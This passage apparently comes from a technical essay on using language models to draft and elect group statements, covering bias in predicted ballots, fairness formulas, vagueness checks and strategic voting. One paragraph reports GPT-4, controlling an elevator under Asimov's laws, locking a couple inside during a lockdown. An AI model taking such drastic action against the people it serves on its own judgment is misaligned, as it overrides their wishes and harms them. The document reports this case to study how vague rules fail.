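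Agencies might also be tempted to use a model in place of people who didn't comment. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this with a collection of 42.3 million comments from 44 agencies. They gave models a proposed rule, asked how it should change, and compared the answers with people's actual comments. Only 18 to 30 percent of the models' feedback matched real comments. The models tended to make broad criticisms, and their feedback lacked the citations and personal experience found in people's comments.

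In their feedback, most of the models also agreed most with government commenters, sharing up to 68 percent of their claims, and least with labor unions, sharing as little as 26 percent. Giving a model a persona didn't remove this skew. These results suggest that a model can't reliably supply a union's view if the union never took part. They don't show that a model would drop a union's comment from a summary, because the models were inventing feedback rather than summarizing it.

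### When the predicted ballots are worse for some people

A minority's view can be included in a draft and still lose a simulated election because the model predicts the minority's ballots badly. Average accuracy can hide this problem. In a hypothetical group of nine, suppose a model orders pairs of drafts correctly 85 percent of the time for seven people and 55 percent of the time for the other two. Its overall accuracy is 78 percent, but its predictions for those two people are barely better than chance.

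Indirect evidence suggests that this could happen. *The Empty Chair* (2025), which describes a tool for raising missing perspectives in group discussions, reviews earlier work and reports that language models tend to model minority perspectives less well and often caricature these groups. Giving the model much more personal context reduces the problem. A person who writes two hundred words may therefore get a better ballot than one who writes a single sentence, whatever their views.

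Other studies have found group differences in ordinary reward models:

- *Rejected Dialects* (2025) reports biases against African American Language, and notes how little developers disclose about who annotates most of the training data.
- *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) compared the average scores that eight leading reward models gave to different groups. All eight showed statistically significant differences. In one of them, Nemotron-4-340B, 24 of the 28 pairs of groups differed. Most of the models had similar patterns, so replacing one with another may not help.
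- *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) tested a reward model on questions about social groups and found that how often it favored the correct answer depended significantly on the group.

None of these studies tested a personalized reward model. Differences in average scores also have little effect on an election that counts only rankings. Such an election goes wrong when the model puts drafts in the wrong order. A builder who checks predicted rankings against real ones should therefore report accuracy separately for each group, including people who write little or in a non-standard dialect.

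The training data are one likely source of problems. Tessler and colleagues report that the sample used to train the Habermas Machine was reasonably representative of the UK, except that it had too few people over 65. They also suggest that the system could count several possible ballots for each person, weighted by probability, instead of a single best guess. When the model can't predict someone's views well, the count would then reflect that uncertainty instead of relying on one confident but wrong ballot. But they acknowledge that this can't fully correct a biased model.

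### Writing for the least satisfied person

Most of these safeguards apply once a draft exists. Blair and Larson object that this gives the drafting model a hidden form of agenda control, because the draft already reflects choices about which parts of people's opinions to emphasize and which trade-offs to make. Their remedy is to account for the least satisfied person during the writing, using the word-by-word search that keeps the four most promising partial texts.

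They treat writing as a series of decisions about the next word, known in mathematics as a Markov decision process. P_i again stands for the probabilities from the model prompted with person i's opinion. For a complete text X made up of the words a₁ to a_L, egalitarian welfare is

EW(X) = min over i of [ log P_i(a₁) + log P_i(a₂ | a₁) + … + log P_i(a_L | a₁ … a_(L−1)) ]

The bracketed expression is the logarithm of the probability that person i's model would write exactly this text. The search can't examine every text, so it may miss the one with the highest minimum.

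This only makes sense if a person's opinion changes the scores of the right words. Blair and Larson tested this by changing single words. With a model prompted to favor stricter gun control, they compared a sentence calling for "less" strict background checks with one calling for "more". The prompt's effect was concentrated on that word, with little effect on an irrelevant remark about the color orange. The other examples, such as chicken or tofu for a vegetarian, showed the same pattern. These are easy cases because the whole disagreement depends on one word.

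A two-person version of the invented chatbot example shows how the method chooses. Ana favors A and Ben favors B. The text so far is "The chatbot reminds users", and it has only three possible endings.

| Ending (invented probabilities) | Ana's model | Ben's model | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| only when they ask (A) | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| at the start of every session (B) | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
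| at sign-up and when they seem confused (D) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Ending D, the compromise, has the highest minimum, so it wins under egalitarian welfare. For a longer text, the search multiplies the probabilities at every step and compares the running products.

### A lottery that no group could improve on

Blair and Larson's second method produces a lottery over complete texts. It is the only part of their work with a proved fairness guarantee. If the lottery publishes text X with probability p(X), person i's expected score is

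U_i(p) = sum over X of p(X) × P_i(X)

The method chooses the probabilities that maximize *Nash welfare*, the product of everyone's expected scores:

NW(p) = U₁(p) × U₂(p) × … × U_n(p)

The product of the scores is zero if anyone's score is zero, so the lottery that maximizes it gives a positive score to every person who would get one from some text. Maximizing the product is the same as maximizing the sum of the scores' logarithms, which computers can do efficiently once they have a list of texts.

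The resulting lottery is in the *ex-ante core*. "Ex ante" means before the draw. The idea is that any group S of the n participants is entitled to its proportional share of the probability. A lottery p is in the core if no group could use its share to do better, which means that there is no group S and no other lottery p′ for which

(|S| / n) × U_i(p′) ≥ U_i(p) for everyone in S, with a strict improvement for at least one of them.

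For Ana and Ben, the best lottery is a coin toss between A and B. Each then has an expected score of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35, and the product of their scores is 0.1225. Always publishing D gives a product of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

The coin toss is in the core. Ben is half the group, so he controls half the probability. If he put it all on B, he would get 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, less than the 0.35 he already has, and the same is true of Ana and A. Together they can't both do better, because no ending has scores that add up to more than 0.7. Always publishing A is not in the core, since it gives Ben 0.1 and he could get 0.3 by putting his half on B. Always publishing D isn't either, because Ana and Ben would both score higher with the coin toss.

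So the lottery and the egalitarian search can differ on whether to choose a compromise. If each person's model had given D a probability of 0.4 and that person's favorite 0.5, the lottery would have chosen D every time. The result depends on treating a probability as a measure of how much someone likes a text, so that 0.6 counts twice as much as 0.3. But a person's language model may give a sentence a high probability because it is fluent or commonplace, not because the person would agree with it.

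The lottery protects minorities in proportion to their size. If seven people's models would write only one text and two people's models only another, the lottery publishes the second text two times in nine. This improves on majority rule for a chatbot that answers the same question many times. But the lottery guarantees a minority only a chance that its text is chosen. If a group needs one policy and the draw goes against the two, the published text may contain none of their positions.

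Blair and Larson tested the guarantee on small artificial trees with three possible words at each of four steps, giving 81 possible texts. As the simulated people became more polarized, groups could more easily improve on a uniform draw and on a rule that always published the text with the highest total score. No group ever improved on the Nash lottery, as the proof implies.

The tree for a real statement is much larger. Even with only two options per word, a fifty-word text has 2⁵⁰ possible versions, more than a thousand trillion. The researchers suggest choosing whole phrases at a time to shrink the tree, but they prove that there is no limit to how much Nash welfare this can lose, because it may remove the texts that everyone likes. The guarantee then covers only the texts that remain, so it does not protect a minority whose position is missing from them.

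### How well the search worked

Blair and Larson tested the egalitarian search on three questions from the Habermas Machine's data, each with four or five opinions. The table shows the perplexity for the least satisfied person on each question, where lower is better.

| Method | Golden age of democracy? | Ties to Europe | Eating animals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search keeping four partial texts | 3.22 | 2.66 | 2.74 | 2.87 |
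| Search looking four words ahead | 4.29 | 3.83 | 4.43 | 4.18 |
| Best of four complete drafts | 8.57 | 6.70 | 3.77 | 6.35 |
| Prompted Habermas Machine | 10.58 | 10.39 | 8.03 | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas Machine | 17.18 | 15.71 | 14.18 | 15.69 |

The search optimized almost exactly what the test measured. It also used a single model, Llama 3.1 8B, to propose the words, simulate the participants and do the scoring. No real people rated the results.

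The winning text on democracy is a good reason to want such ratings. Two of the five participants had said this is a golden age of democracy, and a third thought most Western countries were doing comparatively well. The statement the search produced begins, "We are not living in a golden age of democracy". It contradicts two participants, yet it scored best on a measure meant to protect the least satisfied person.

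This may happen because perplexity is an average over all the words, so one objectionable word hardly changes it. In a forty-word text, a word to which someone's model gives a probability of 1 in 100 raises the perplexity by only about 12 percent compared with a word given a probability of 1. The word "not" can therefore reverse a person's position while barely raising the perplexity, if the rest of the sentence is predictable.

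The measure may also reward general statements. In a single run on 41 opinions about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the surrounding county, the search scored 3.29 and the prompted Habermas Machine 14.08, where lower is better. The search's text called for affordable housing, better transport, mental health services and a welcoming community. The Habermas Machine's text was more specific and included renters' rights, arts education and support for refugees. A resident whose main concern was renters' rights would find it only in the Habermas Machine's text, despite its much worse score.

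Further experiments used a different model, Gemma 2 9B, to write statements on five questions. To help judge the statements, Llama computed the perplexity for the least satisfied person, and GPT-4.1 ranked the six methods' statements on behalf of each participant. The last column gives the average of the worst rank assigned for any participant, where 1 is best and 6 is worst.

| Method | Perplexity, scored by Gemma | Perplexity, scored by Llama | Worst rank, judged by GPT-4.1 |
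|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 complete drafts | 7.43 | 7.58 | 3.33 |
| Best of 10 complete drafts | 9.03 | 7.67 | 4.33 |
| Search keeping four partial texts | 7.84 | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Best of 5 complete drafts | 9.75 | 7.67 | 5.33 |
| Prompted Habermas Machine | 17.11 | 12.48 | 5.40 |
| Search looking three words ahead | 8.01 | 8.49 | 5.80 |

The search that kept four partial texts did nearly as well as the best of 50 drafts when Gemma scored its own writing. When Llama scored the texts, the search did worse than even the best of five drafts. Part of its lead under Gemma's scoring probably came from fitting that model's quirks. Keeping eight partial texts instead of four worsened the results on every measure.

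Writing many complete drafts and choosing the one that looks best for the least satisfied person is simpler, and it worked better in these tests. But Bakker and colleagues did nearly the same thing in 2022, selecting drafts by the minimum predicted rating, and real participants' ratings showed no benefit. Blair and Larson use a different reward signal and different models, so their result could differ, but finding out would require people's own ratings. Until researchers understand the methods better, Blair and Larson recommend using the outputs as material for group discussion rather than as binding decisions.

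## Detecting vague and inconsistent compromises

In the invented companion-chatbot example, suppose the drafting model offers the nine people one more policy, candidate E, which reads in full "be honest in a way that respects each user". All nine rate it at 6. The four people who find repeated notices patronizing take "respects" to mean that the chatbot won't interrupt them, while the three who want a notice at every session take "honest" to mean that they will get one.

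| Invented results | D: sign-up, then as needed | E: honest and respectful |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 5.67 | 6.00 |
| Lowest rating | 5 | 6 |
| Test cases settled, out of ten | 8 | 1 |

E also beats A by 5 to 4, B by 6 to 3 and C by 7 to 2. It beats D by 3 to 0, because the other six people rate D and E equally. The mean, the minimum and the Schulze method would therefore all elect E, but the operator still wouldn't know when to remind anyone.

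The last row of the table is based on ten short descriptions of situations the chatbot will face, such as a new user signing up. A text settles a case if at least eight of nine independent readers agree on what it requires there. E settles only one case, in which a user asks outright whether they are talking to a person. If the operator only allows candidate texts that settle at least six cases, E is excluded and D wins again. A, B and C are plain instructions and pass easily.

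### Why agreement can reward saying little

Every specific commitment in a text gives someone a reason to object. Suppose each person has a 1 percent chance of objecting to a given clause, independently of everyone else. The clause would draw no objection 95 percent of the time in a group of five, but only about once in 23,000 times in a group of 1,000. A system that tried to avoid every objection would have to remove almost everything specific as the group grew. This is one way it could end up producing the short, bland statements that Tessler and colleagues warned about in 2026.

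The strength of this pressure depends on how the system picks a winner. Egalitarian welfare is meant to protect minorities, but it is also the formula most likely to select a text like E, because a single strong objection can defeat a draft. With the Schulze method, an objection matters only if it changes the outcome of a head-to-head contest.

In a simulated election, the model that predicts the ballots may also favor generic text. In *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) used GPT-4o to predict how much each person would like a generated statement, and observed that language models tend to rate short, generic statements more favorably.

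People can learn to exploit such a score. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, asked 44 university students to draft policies on the minimum wage and on whether companies should favor domestic job applicants. A model predicted how strongly each of 90 previously interviewed people would support a draft, and the students with the most popular proposals earned a $50 bonus. Some students could listen to the interviewees' reasons, while others saw only how support was distributed. Both groups reached average predicted support of about 70 to 75 percent. One student who saw only the distribution described adding "more and more words that kind of mask the meaning". A student who had heard the reasons concluded that "the less you say, it seems better".

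These interviews show that the temptation exists, but not how much vagueness it produced. The two groups' drafts scored almost the same for specificity (1.68 and 1.57 on a scale from 0 to 3), and the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Measuring how much a text settles

Generated statements for small groups have not looked especially empty, and the outside raters in 2024 found them more informative than those written by human mediators. But the raters judged how the statements read, and a statement can read well without giving any guidance on what to do.

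Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, measure ambiguity by how much readers disagree when they apply a text. Each reader considers a case and answers two questions: does the text permit this, and does it prohibit this? A reader who answers yes and then no counts as 1, and one who answers no and then yes counts as 0. Anyone who gives the same answer twice counts as 0.5, because that reader can't tell how the text applies. If m is the average over all readers, the disagreement score for the case is

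d = 4 × m × (1 − m)

A case's score is 0 when every reader reaches the same clear verdict and 1 when they split evenly. It is also 1 when every reader answers no to both questions, so agreement that the text is silent doesn't lower the score. The text's ambiguity score is the average over all cases. These averages are comparable only between texts that the same kinds of readers have applied to the same cases.

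The researchers tried this on 20 university speech policies they had written. The vaguest included "The university affirms its commitment to truth", and one of the most precise followed the US legal test for incitement. For each policy, 30 American adults, split equally among Republicans, Democrats and independents, applied it to 20 real campus controversies. The researchers then repeated the exercise with readers simulated by a language model. The human and simulated ambiguity scores had a rank correlation of 0.48, where 1 would mean that they put the policies in the same order. The match was moderate, but far better than when the researchers simply asked a model to rate each policy's ambiguity.

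Asking models to rate vagueness directly worked even worse on 20 policies written to fool such ratings, with cases modeled on Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic. Half the policies sounded vague but led readers to the same verdicts, and the other half sounded concrete but relied on a disputed term. The models ranked them in nearly the reverse of the correct order. Since the policies were written to expose this weakness, the result doesn't show how often the weakness matters in practice, but it is still a good reason not to rely on asking a model how vague a draft is.

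#### Whether vaguer statements win more support

Dong and colleagues, who include Bakker, also scored Habermas Machine statements from the 2024 data, about 70 on each of eight questions. They considered only groups that started with at least one supporter and one opponent. Fewer participants strongly agreed with the more ambiguous statements, and more slightly agreed or were neutral. The share who disagreed changed little. The vaguer statements seem to have made supporters less enthusiastic without winning over opponents.

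They also found no reliable benefit from ambiguity in four discussions on Pol.is, a platform where people vote on one another's short statements. One discussion was about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three were about climate policy in Austria. They scored each statement by its support in whichever of two opposing groups liked it less, and vaguer statements didn't score higher.

If that holds more widely, a real group would probably give E more 4s and 5s than the invented one does. But the ambiguity scores came from simulated readers, and the analysis didn't control for statement length. Most of the Habermas Machine statements had probably also won a simulated election before anyone rated them, so the comparison can't show whether that election had already favored vaguer drafts. Together with Boehmer and colleagues' observation about model ratings, the results suggest that predicted ballots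 need more protection against vagueness than real ones.

#### Abstract words and detailed arguments

Other measures look at the wording or structure of a text. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had groups of people and AI agents describe the same abstract shape over 40 rounds, in changing pairs, until they settled on shared descriptions. When agents made up three-quarters of a group rather than an eighth, the words were about 9 percent less concrete and the descriptions contained about 2 percent fewer ideas per unit of text. The share of descriptions that used an analogy from everyday life fell from 80 to 5 percent, and typical words changed from "rabbit" and "sit" to "triangle" and "asymmetrical".

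The agents' descriptions were also much more alike than the people's before any interaction, which the researchers attribute to the agents' shared training. This similarity is a concern for a system that needs its sixteen drafts to differ. But the experiment did not require anyone to settle a conflict of values, and abstract wording is not always vague. For example, "a triangle above a square" is more abstract than "a rabbit" but may be easier to apply. Dong and colleagues likewise found almost no relationship between a dictionary-based concreteness score and how much people disagreed when applying the speech policies.

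*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) measures how specific an argument is by arranging it as a tree, with the main claim at the root and more specific points on the branches, and taking the length of the longest branch as the score. This score reflects how fully a text argues its case, but a model could support E with four layers of reasons and still leave nine of the ten test cases open.

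Ravi and colleagues' scale is closer to what an operator needs. A text scores 0 for no clear stance, 1 for a general direction, 2 for one specified parameter, and 3 for several interdependent ones. E would get 0 or 1, B would get 2 for specifying "every session", and D might get 3. The scale wouldn't detect that readers disagree about when a user "seems mistaken", and this disagreement is why D settles eight cases instead of ten.

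### Rewarding detail as well as agreement

Boehmer and colleagues correct for the bias toward generic text by asking the model for two scores from 1 to 6. *Agreement* is how far the person would agree with the statement. *Specificity* is how many of the details in that person's own opinion appear in it. The combined score is

agreement − k × (6 − specificity) / 5

where k sets how heavily missing detail counts. Because the details come from the person's own opinion, the formula also penalizes a text that leaves that person's points out.

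Suppose, with invented scores, that a model predicts agreement of 6 and specificity of 1 for draft E, and agreement of 5 and specificity of 4 for draft D. At k = 1, the value the researchers used, E still wins by 5.0 to 4.6. At k = 2, D wins by 4.2 to 4.0. The penalty at k = 1 is never more than one point, so a designer should try several values of k on drafts already known to be empty.

Ravi and colleagues measure quality separately from support. Their quality score gives equal weight to specificity, justification, and acknowledgement of opposing views. A text with no clear stance could therefore get 0.67 out of 1 with full marks on the other two criteria, more than the 0.46 average of the better of the two student groups. A separate pass mark for specificity avoids this, because good reasons and wide support can't make up for an instruction that nobody can follow.

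Other remedies apply while the model is writing. Boehmer and colleagues prompt for a single clear and very detailed stance and set a minimum length. The minimum may be necessary, since they found that GPT-4o often wrote less than its word limit allowed, but a writer can still meet it by padding, like the student who masked a policy's meaning with extra words.

Models can write specific compromises when the task requires it. Bhattacharyya and colleagues give an example for two people with opposing views of safety in their neighborhood. In the compromise, pairs of volunteers would take turns hosting evening activities in the park, so that families use the space and drug dealing becomes less likely. The plan is specific enough that either person could object to its details.

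Participants can also catch vagueness themselves if they can object to it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) finds that critics of the Habermas Machine commonly argue that people should be able to trace and contest how a text represents their contributions, not only endorse it. A critique round lets them contest it. Asking each person what they think the draft would require in a particular case would make their critiques more useful than asking only whether they like the draft.

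### When vagueness is worth having

Bhattacharyya and colleagues distinguish consensus from compromise with the example of a household choosing dinner. The members may all want meat, though some want beef and others chicken or lamb. Their agreement on meat is a consensus, but it doesn't settle what to cook. Agreeing to have chicken tonight because there is only chicken in the refrigerator is a compromise.

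Still, people sometimes have good reasons to agree only in part. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes how people with different fundamental values make law together. They may agree on a result and leave out the reasons. For example, two judges might both protect a protester's speech, one out of concern for individual autonomy and the other out of concern for open debate. They may also agree on a broad principle, such as freedom of speech, and decide later how to apply it.

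Sunstein mainly defends leaving out the deeper reasons. This saves time, makes it easier to revise the law as views change, and spares the losing side a ruling that its deepest beliefs are wrong. In the invented example, this supports D, because the nine people can accept a reminder at sign-up and another when a user seems confused, even if they disagree about how to weigh candor against comfort. E leaves out what the chatbot should do, which is harder to defend on these grounds.

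Leaving a text's application open can be right when the important cases lie in the future, because a law that specifies too much may not fit technology that doesn't exist yet. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) explains that it can also be the only way to pass anything, because lawmakers are more willing to vote for a text if each can expect their own reading to prevail. This is consistent with the results from the Habermas Machine and Pol.is, since legislators who have bargained over a bill may value an ambiguity that members of the public find unhelpful when they read a statement for the first time.

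But He and colleagues stress that vague laws work because other institutions fill the gaps. Agencies write detailed regulations, courts follow earlier rulings and can strike down a law that is too vague, and records of the debate show what the drafters meant. AI companies that train models on written principles mostly lack such safeguards.

The reminder question comes up from the chatbot's first session onward. If the group adopts E, the model will have to settle the dispute separately in each conversation, where none of the nine will see its decision. He and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 controlled an elevator under the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people or let them come to harm through inaction. When a couple wanted to go to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus, the model locked them in the elevator. The laws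 don't specify whether protecting people includes confining them, so the model had to decide.

He and colleagues also measured how often such gaps appear. They adapted 56 rules from Claude's constitution, the principles Anthropic published for its model, and had five open models judge whether the responses in 1,000 real conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that responses should "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85 percent of them. Some of this disagreement probably arose because a rule had little to do with the conversation, but that problem also occurs in deployment.

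Unclear wording can also lead to disputes between people later. Hall and Paschal, whose work Dong and colleagues summarize, had language models score the clarity of prediction-market contracts, which pay out if a specified event happens. When a contract that later led to a dispute was compared with one that didn't, the disputed contract had the lower clarity score about 75 percent of the time.

A selection design has the same problem if one of its candidates is vague. In 1995, Quebec came within about a percentage point of voting for sovereignty in a referendum whose question left real doubt about what a "yes" would authorize. Canada later gave its House of Commons the power to judge, before a referendum, whether such a question is clear.

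A group that wants to leave a question open can limit the harm from vagueness by listing the unsettled cases, naming who will decide them and setting a date to review the decisions. With a synthesis design, the operator already has the participants' opinions and critiques, which could help interpret unclear parts of the text, just as a record of legislative debate can help interpret a law.

### When majorities contradict one another

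A text can be specific and still be inconsistent. Suppose three people vote on whether immersion (long, absorbed use of a companion chatbot) harms some users, whether reminders reduce that harm, and whether to require reminders. Each accepts the requirement if and only if the first two claims are both true.

| Invented votes | Immersion harms some users | Reminders reduce that harm | Require reminders |
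|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Person 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Person 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |

Each person is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*.

Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They considered methods that accept any consistent set of views from each person, treat everyone equally, and decide every claim by the same rule, using only the votes on that claim. No such method can always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgments when the claims are linked as they are here.

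A group can avoid inconsistency by giving up completeness and adopting only the claims everyone accepts. These claims can't contradict each other, because each person accepts all of them and holds a consistent view. But in this example the group would adopt nothing, since none of the three claims has unanimous support. Saying less to avoid inconsistency brings back the problem of vagueness.

#### Clause by clause or as a whole

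If the group votes clause by clause, the policy will contain the contradiction. The three winning clauses would state that immersion harms some users, that reminders reduce the harm, and that the company won't require reminders. The group could instead vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion, but then the company would require reminders even though two of the three people oppose requiring them. If the group voted only on the conclusion, the company wouldn't require reminders. The group should choose between these procedures before anyone knows how people will vote.

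Principles that people approve one at a time can also conflict with each other. In Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project, about 1,000 American adults submitted principles for a model and voted on them individually. According to He and colleagues, one submission asked AI to accept people of all races, religions and sexual orientations, and another opposed training on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. The developers filtered out such direct clashes, but other conflicts remained. For example, an instruction to be as helpful to the user as possible often conflicts with the safety rules. American courts can refuse to apply either of two provisions that truly contradict each other, and He and colleagues suggest a similar check for AI principles.

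Electing a whole text avoids the dilemma if each candidate text is consistent. Person 1 would submit a text that requires reminders, and the other two would submit texts that don't, each for a different reason. The winning text would be one person's complete position. However, any consistent winner has to reject at least one claim that a majority accepts.

This protection applies only within a single election. If the group adopts a statement about the harms of immersion in March and elects a reminder policy in June, the contradiction can reappear between the two documents. A company that regularly consults the public on model behavior should therefore compare each new text with those it has already adopted.

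A written synthesis can hide a contradiction in smooth prose. A model trying to reflect the majority on every point might write, "We recognize that immersion can harm some users and that reminders help to protect them, while trusting companies to decide whether to provide them." The word "while" makes the two halves sound compatible, and each of the three people can find something to like. To notice the contradiction, a reader has to stop and ask why the group doesn't require reminders if they help protect people from harm.

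Some evidence suggests that generated compromises are no more prone to contradiction than those written by people. Outside raters in Tessler and colleagues' 2024 experiments judged the Habermas Machine's statements slightly less illogical than those of human mediators. But the raters may have missed some contradictions because the prose was fluent.

### Checking a text against cases

The following procedure tests for vagueness and inconsistency. An operator can use it to check a single draft or to decide which candidate responses to include in an election.

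1. **Collect the cases before drafting.** Take some from real conversations and ask people on each side of the dispute to contribute others. Dong and colleagues also had a model read pairs of policies and write cases that would comply with one and violate the other, which is a quick way to find where the candidates differ. Keep a few cases from the drafting model so that it can't write around them.
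2. **Set the pass mark.** Do this before anyone sees the drafts, or the operator may choose a mark that suits a favorite.
3. **Have several readers apply the text independently.** Each reader sees the text and the cases, says whether the text permits or prohibits what happens in each case, and doesn't discuss the answers. Some readers should have taken no part in the drafting, because participants know what they meant and may read it into the text.
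4. **Compare the verdicts.** Calculate the disagreement for every case, and look at the individual cases as well as the average.
5. **Compare the reasons with the instructions.** Give some readers only the text's reasons and others only its instructions, and ask both groups what should happen in each case. If they reach opposite verdicts, the text probably contradicts itself. Do the same with related texts that the group has already adopted.
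6. **Return the failures to the participants.** They can revise the text or decide openly to leave a case unsettled, and then vote on the new version.

The fifth step is necessary because a contradictory text can pass the fourth. Most readers of the synthesis about immersion would agree that it allows a company to skip reminders. Only readers who saw just the reasons would be likely to conclude that a company is not allowed to skip them.

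The next table shows the third and fourth steps applied to four of the ten invented cases. The chatbot gives no reminder in any of the four, and the table lists how many of nine readers think the text required one.

| Invented case | D: readers saying "required" | D: disagreement | E: readers saying "required" | E: disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new user completes sign-up | 9 | 0 | 5 | 0.99 |
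| A user asks whether they are talking to a person | 8 | 0.40 | 9 | 0 |
| A cheerful regular user opens a tenth session that week | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.99 |
| A user says they have booked a restaurant table for two | 5 | 0.99 | 3 | 0.89 |

D's average over these cases is 0.35 and E's is 0.72. The last row also shows the group what to fix in D. Some readers think the user who booked the table has mistaken the chatbot for a person, while others think the user is playing along. Research by Chen and Zhang, which Dong and colleagues describe, suggests checking whether the readers disagree because they lack information. If so, adding context to the case may resolve the disagreement. If they have the same information and still differ, the participants need to discuss what "mistaken" should mean.

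Models can do much of the reading, but nine runs of one model aren't nine independent readers. He and colleagues found that all five of their models tended to read rules broadly, though by different amounts and with exceptions for particular rules. Using models from several developers is therefore better. Clifford and colleagues found that different interpreters of the same written principles agreed only 73 percent of the time.

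Instructions on how to read a text can reduce the disagreement. He and colleagues tested 12 methods of interpretation borrowed from law, such as keeping narrowly to the wording or following the rule's broader purpose. On the five rules that caused the most disagreement, the models were generally more consistent with such guidance than without it, though the best method varied by rule. If the readers in a check receive such an instruction, the deployed chatbot needs it too, or the check will have tested a different policy from the one the chatbot follows.

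The check can be small. When Dong and colleagues tested the 20 speech policies with simulated readers, about 8 readers and 15 cases produced almost the same ranking as the full set of 30 readers and 20 cases. Human readers are affordable for the last few candidates. Each participant in their study was paid $6 to apply two policies to 20 cases, which typically took 18 minutes. At that rate, paying 30 people to check two finalists would cost $180. Since simulated readers matched people only moderately well, it makes sense to screen all the drafts with models and have people check the finalists.

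A high score shows only that people can tell what a text requires. A policy of never reminding anyone would give a clear answer in all ten cases, including the one in which a distressed user asks whether anybody is there. The check can remove E from the ballot, but the nine people still have to vote on the remaining texts.

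## Limiting manipulation by participants, operators and models

In the invented companion-chatbot example, policy D (a reminder at sign-up and another when a user seems mistaken or distressed) wins if all nine people rate the policies honestly. But the four people who favor policy A (reminders only when the user asks) could do slightly better by lying, since their honest ratings are 7 for A and 6 for D. If the policy with the highest total wins, they can rate everything except A at 1.

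| Total rating (invented) | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 35 | 33 | 42 | 51 | D |
| The four rate everything but A at 1 | 35 | 33 | 30 | 31 | A |
| The three who favor B respond by rating D at 7 | 35 | 33 | 30 | 37 | D |

When A replaces D, each of the four who exaggerate gains one point by their honest ratings, and each of the other five loses four points. The three who favor B can restore D by exaggerating too, but only if they guess what the four will do.

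Choosing by the lowest rating is even easier to exploit, because one person is enough. D's lowest honest rating is 5 and C's is 4. If one of the two people who favor C rates D at 3, C wins. Because the rule is meant to protect the least satisfied person, people can benefit from pretending to be that person. The median is more resistant to exaggeration in this case. After the four exaggerate, D's median rating falls from 6 to 5, but D still wins because B and C have medians of 4 and A has 2.

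Under the Schulze method, the four can't elect A, because the other five people rank A last and A loses every head-to-head vote by 5 to 4 whatever the four do. They can move D to the bottom of their ballots, but a ranking doesn't let them claim that the gap between A and D is enormous.

### Why every voting rule has this problem

Other ballots leave the Schulze method open to strategy. In the invented circular ballots, four people ranked A > B > C, three ranked B > C > A and two ranked C > A > B. The method elected A, the last choice of the three people who ranked B first. If those three instead voted C > B > A, C would beat both A and B by 5 to 4 and win, giving them their second choice instead of their last.

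The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem* in the 1970s. It applies when voters may submit any ranking, at least three candidates could win, and the voting rule always chooses a single winner without using chance. Under any such rule, either one voter dictates the result or a voter can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking.

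Gibbard's version extends beyond rankings to any procedure that doesn't use chance. It shows that unless one person dictates the result, someone will have no submission that is best regardless of what others submit. An operator therefore can't escape the problem by collecting ratings or paragraphs instead of ballots. Drawing one ballot at random and adopting its first choice would remove any reason to lie, but this method has drawbacks. In the invented example, it would elect A four times in nine and would never elect D, which is nobody's first choice.

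The theorem doesn't show how often strategic voting benefits a voter or how hard it is to find a strategy that works. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, trained more than 100,000 neural networks to vote strategically under eight rules, in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. The networks had only partial information about the other ballots. They easily learned to exploit Borda count but had little success with instant runoff, although a voter who knew every ballot could benefit from exploiting it. Two rules that always elect a Condorcet winner when there is one were the most resistant overall. The Schulze method also has this property, so it may resist manipulation well too. The result for Borda suggests that preference training may be easy to manipulate, because it ranks responses by Borda count under ideal conditions.

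Secrecy also limits manipulation by voters. *Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information* (Conitzer, Walsh and Xia, 2011) shows that, under many common rules, a voter who knows nothing about how others will vote has no false ballot that is never worse for them than an honest one and sometimes better. An operator should therefore keep ballots and running totals private until voting closes. *Strategic Voting Under Uncertainty About the Voting Method* (2019) explores another barrier, leaving voters unsure which rule will count their ballots. The risk would outweigh the benefit here, because an operator who hasn't committed to a rule can pick the one that elects its favorite response.

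### What free text adds

The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, but participants also influence the result through what they write. Tessler and colleagues acknowledged in 2026 that the system assumes people state their views sincerely. They expect that some participants could learn to manipulate it through repeated use, even without understanding how it works, and call for adversarial testing. People in ordinary deliberations also sometimes adopt extreme positions to gain influence.

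#### Exaggerated opinions

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Opinion Manipulation in Multiplex Networks*, give a mathematical model of a platform that computes a consensus as a weighted average of people's reports. Each person wants the consensus to be close to their own opinion, but pays a cost for reporting anything else, such as effort or damage to their reputation. When there is one channel for reports, each person's best choice satisfies

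report − consensus = (1 + w/c) × (opinion − consensus)

where w is the weight of that person's report and c sets how costly it is to misreport. Everyone whose opinion differs from the consensus overstates the difference, and those with more influence or lower costs overstate it more. The disagreement that the platform observes is therefore larger than the real disagreement.

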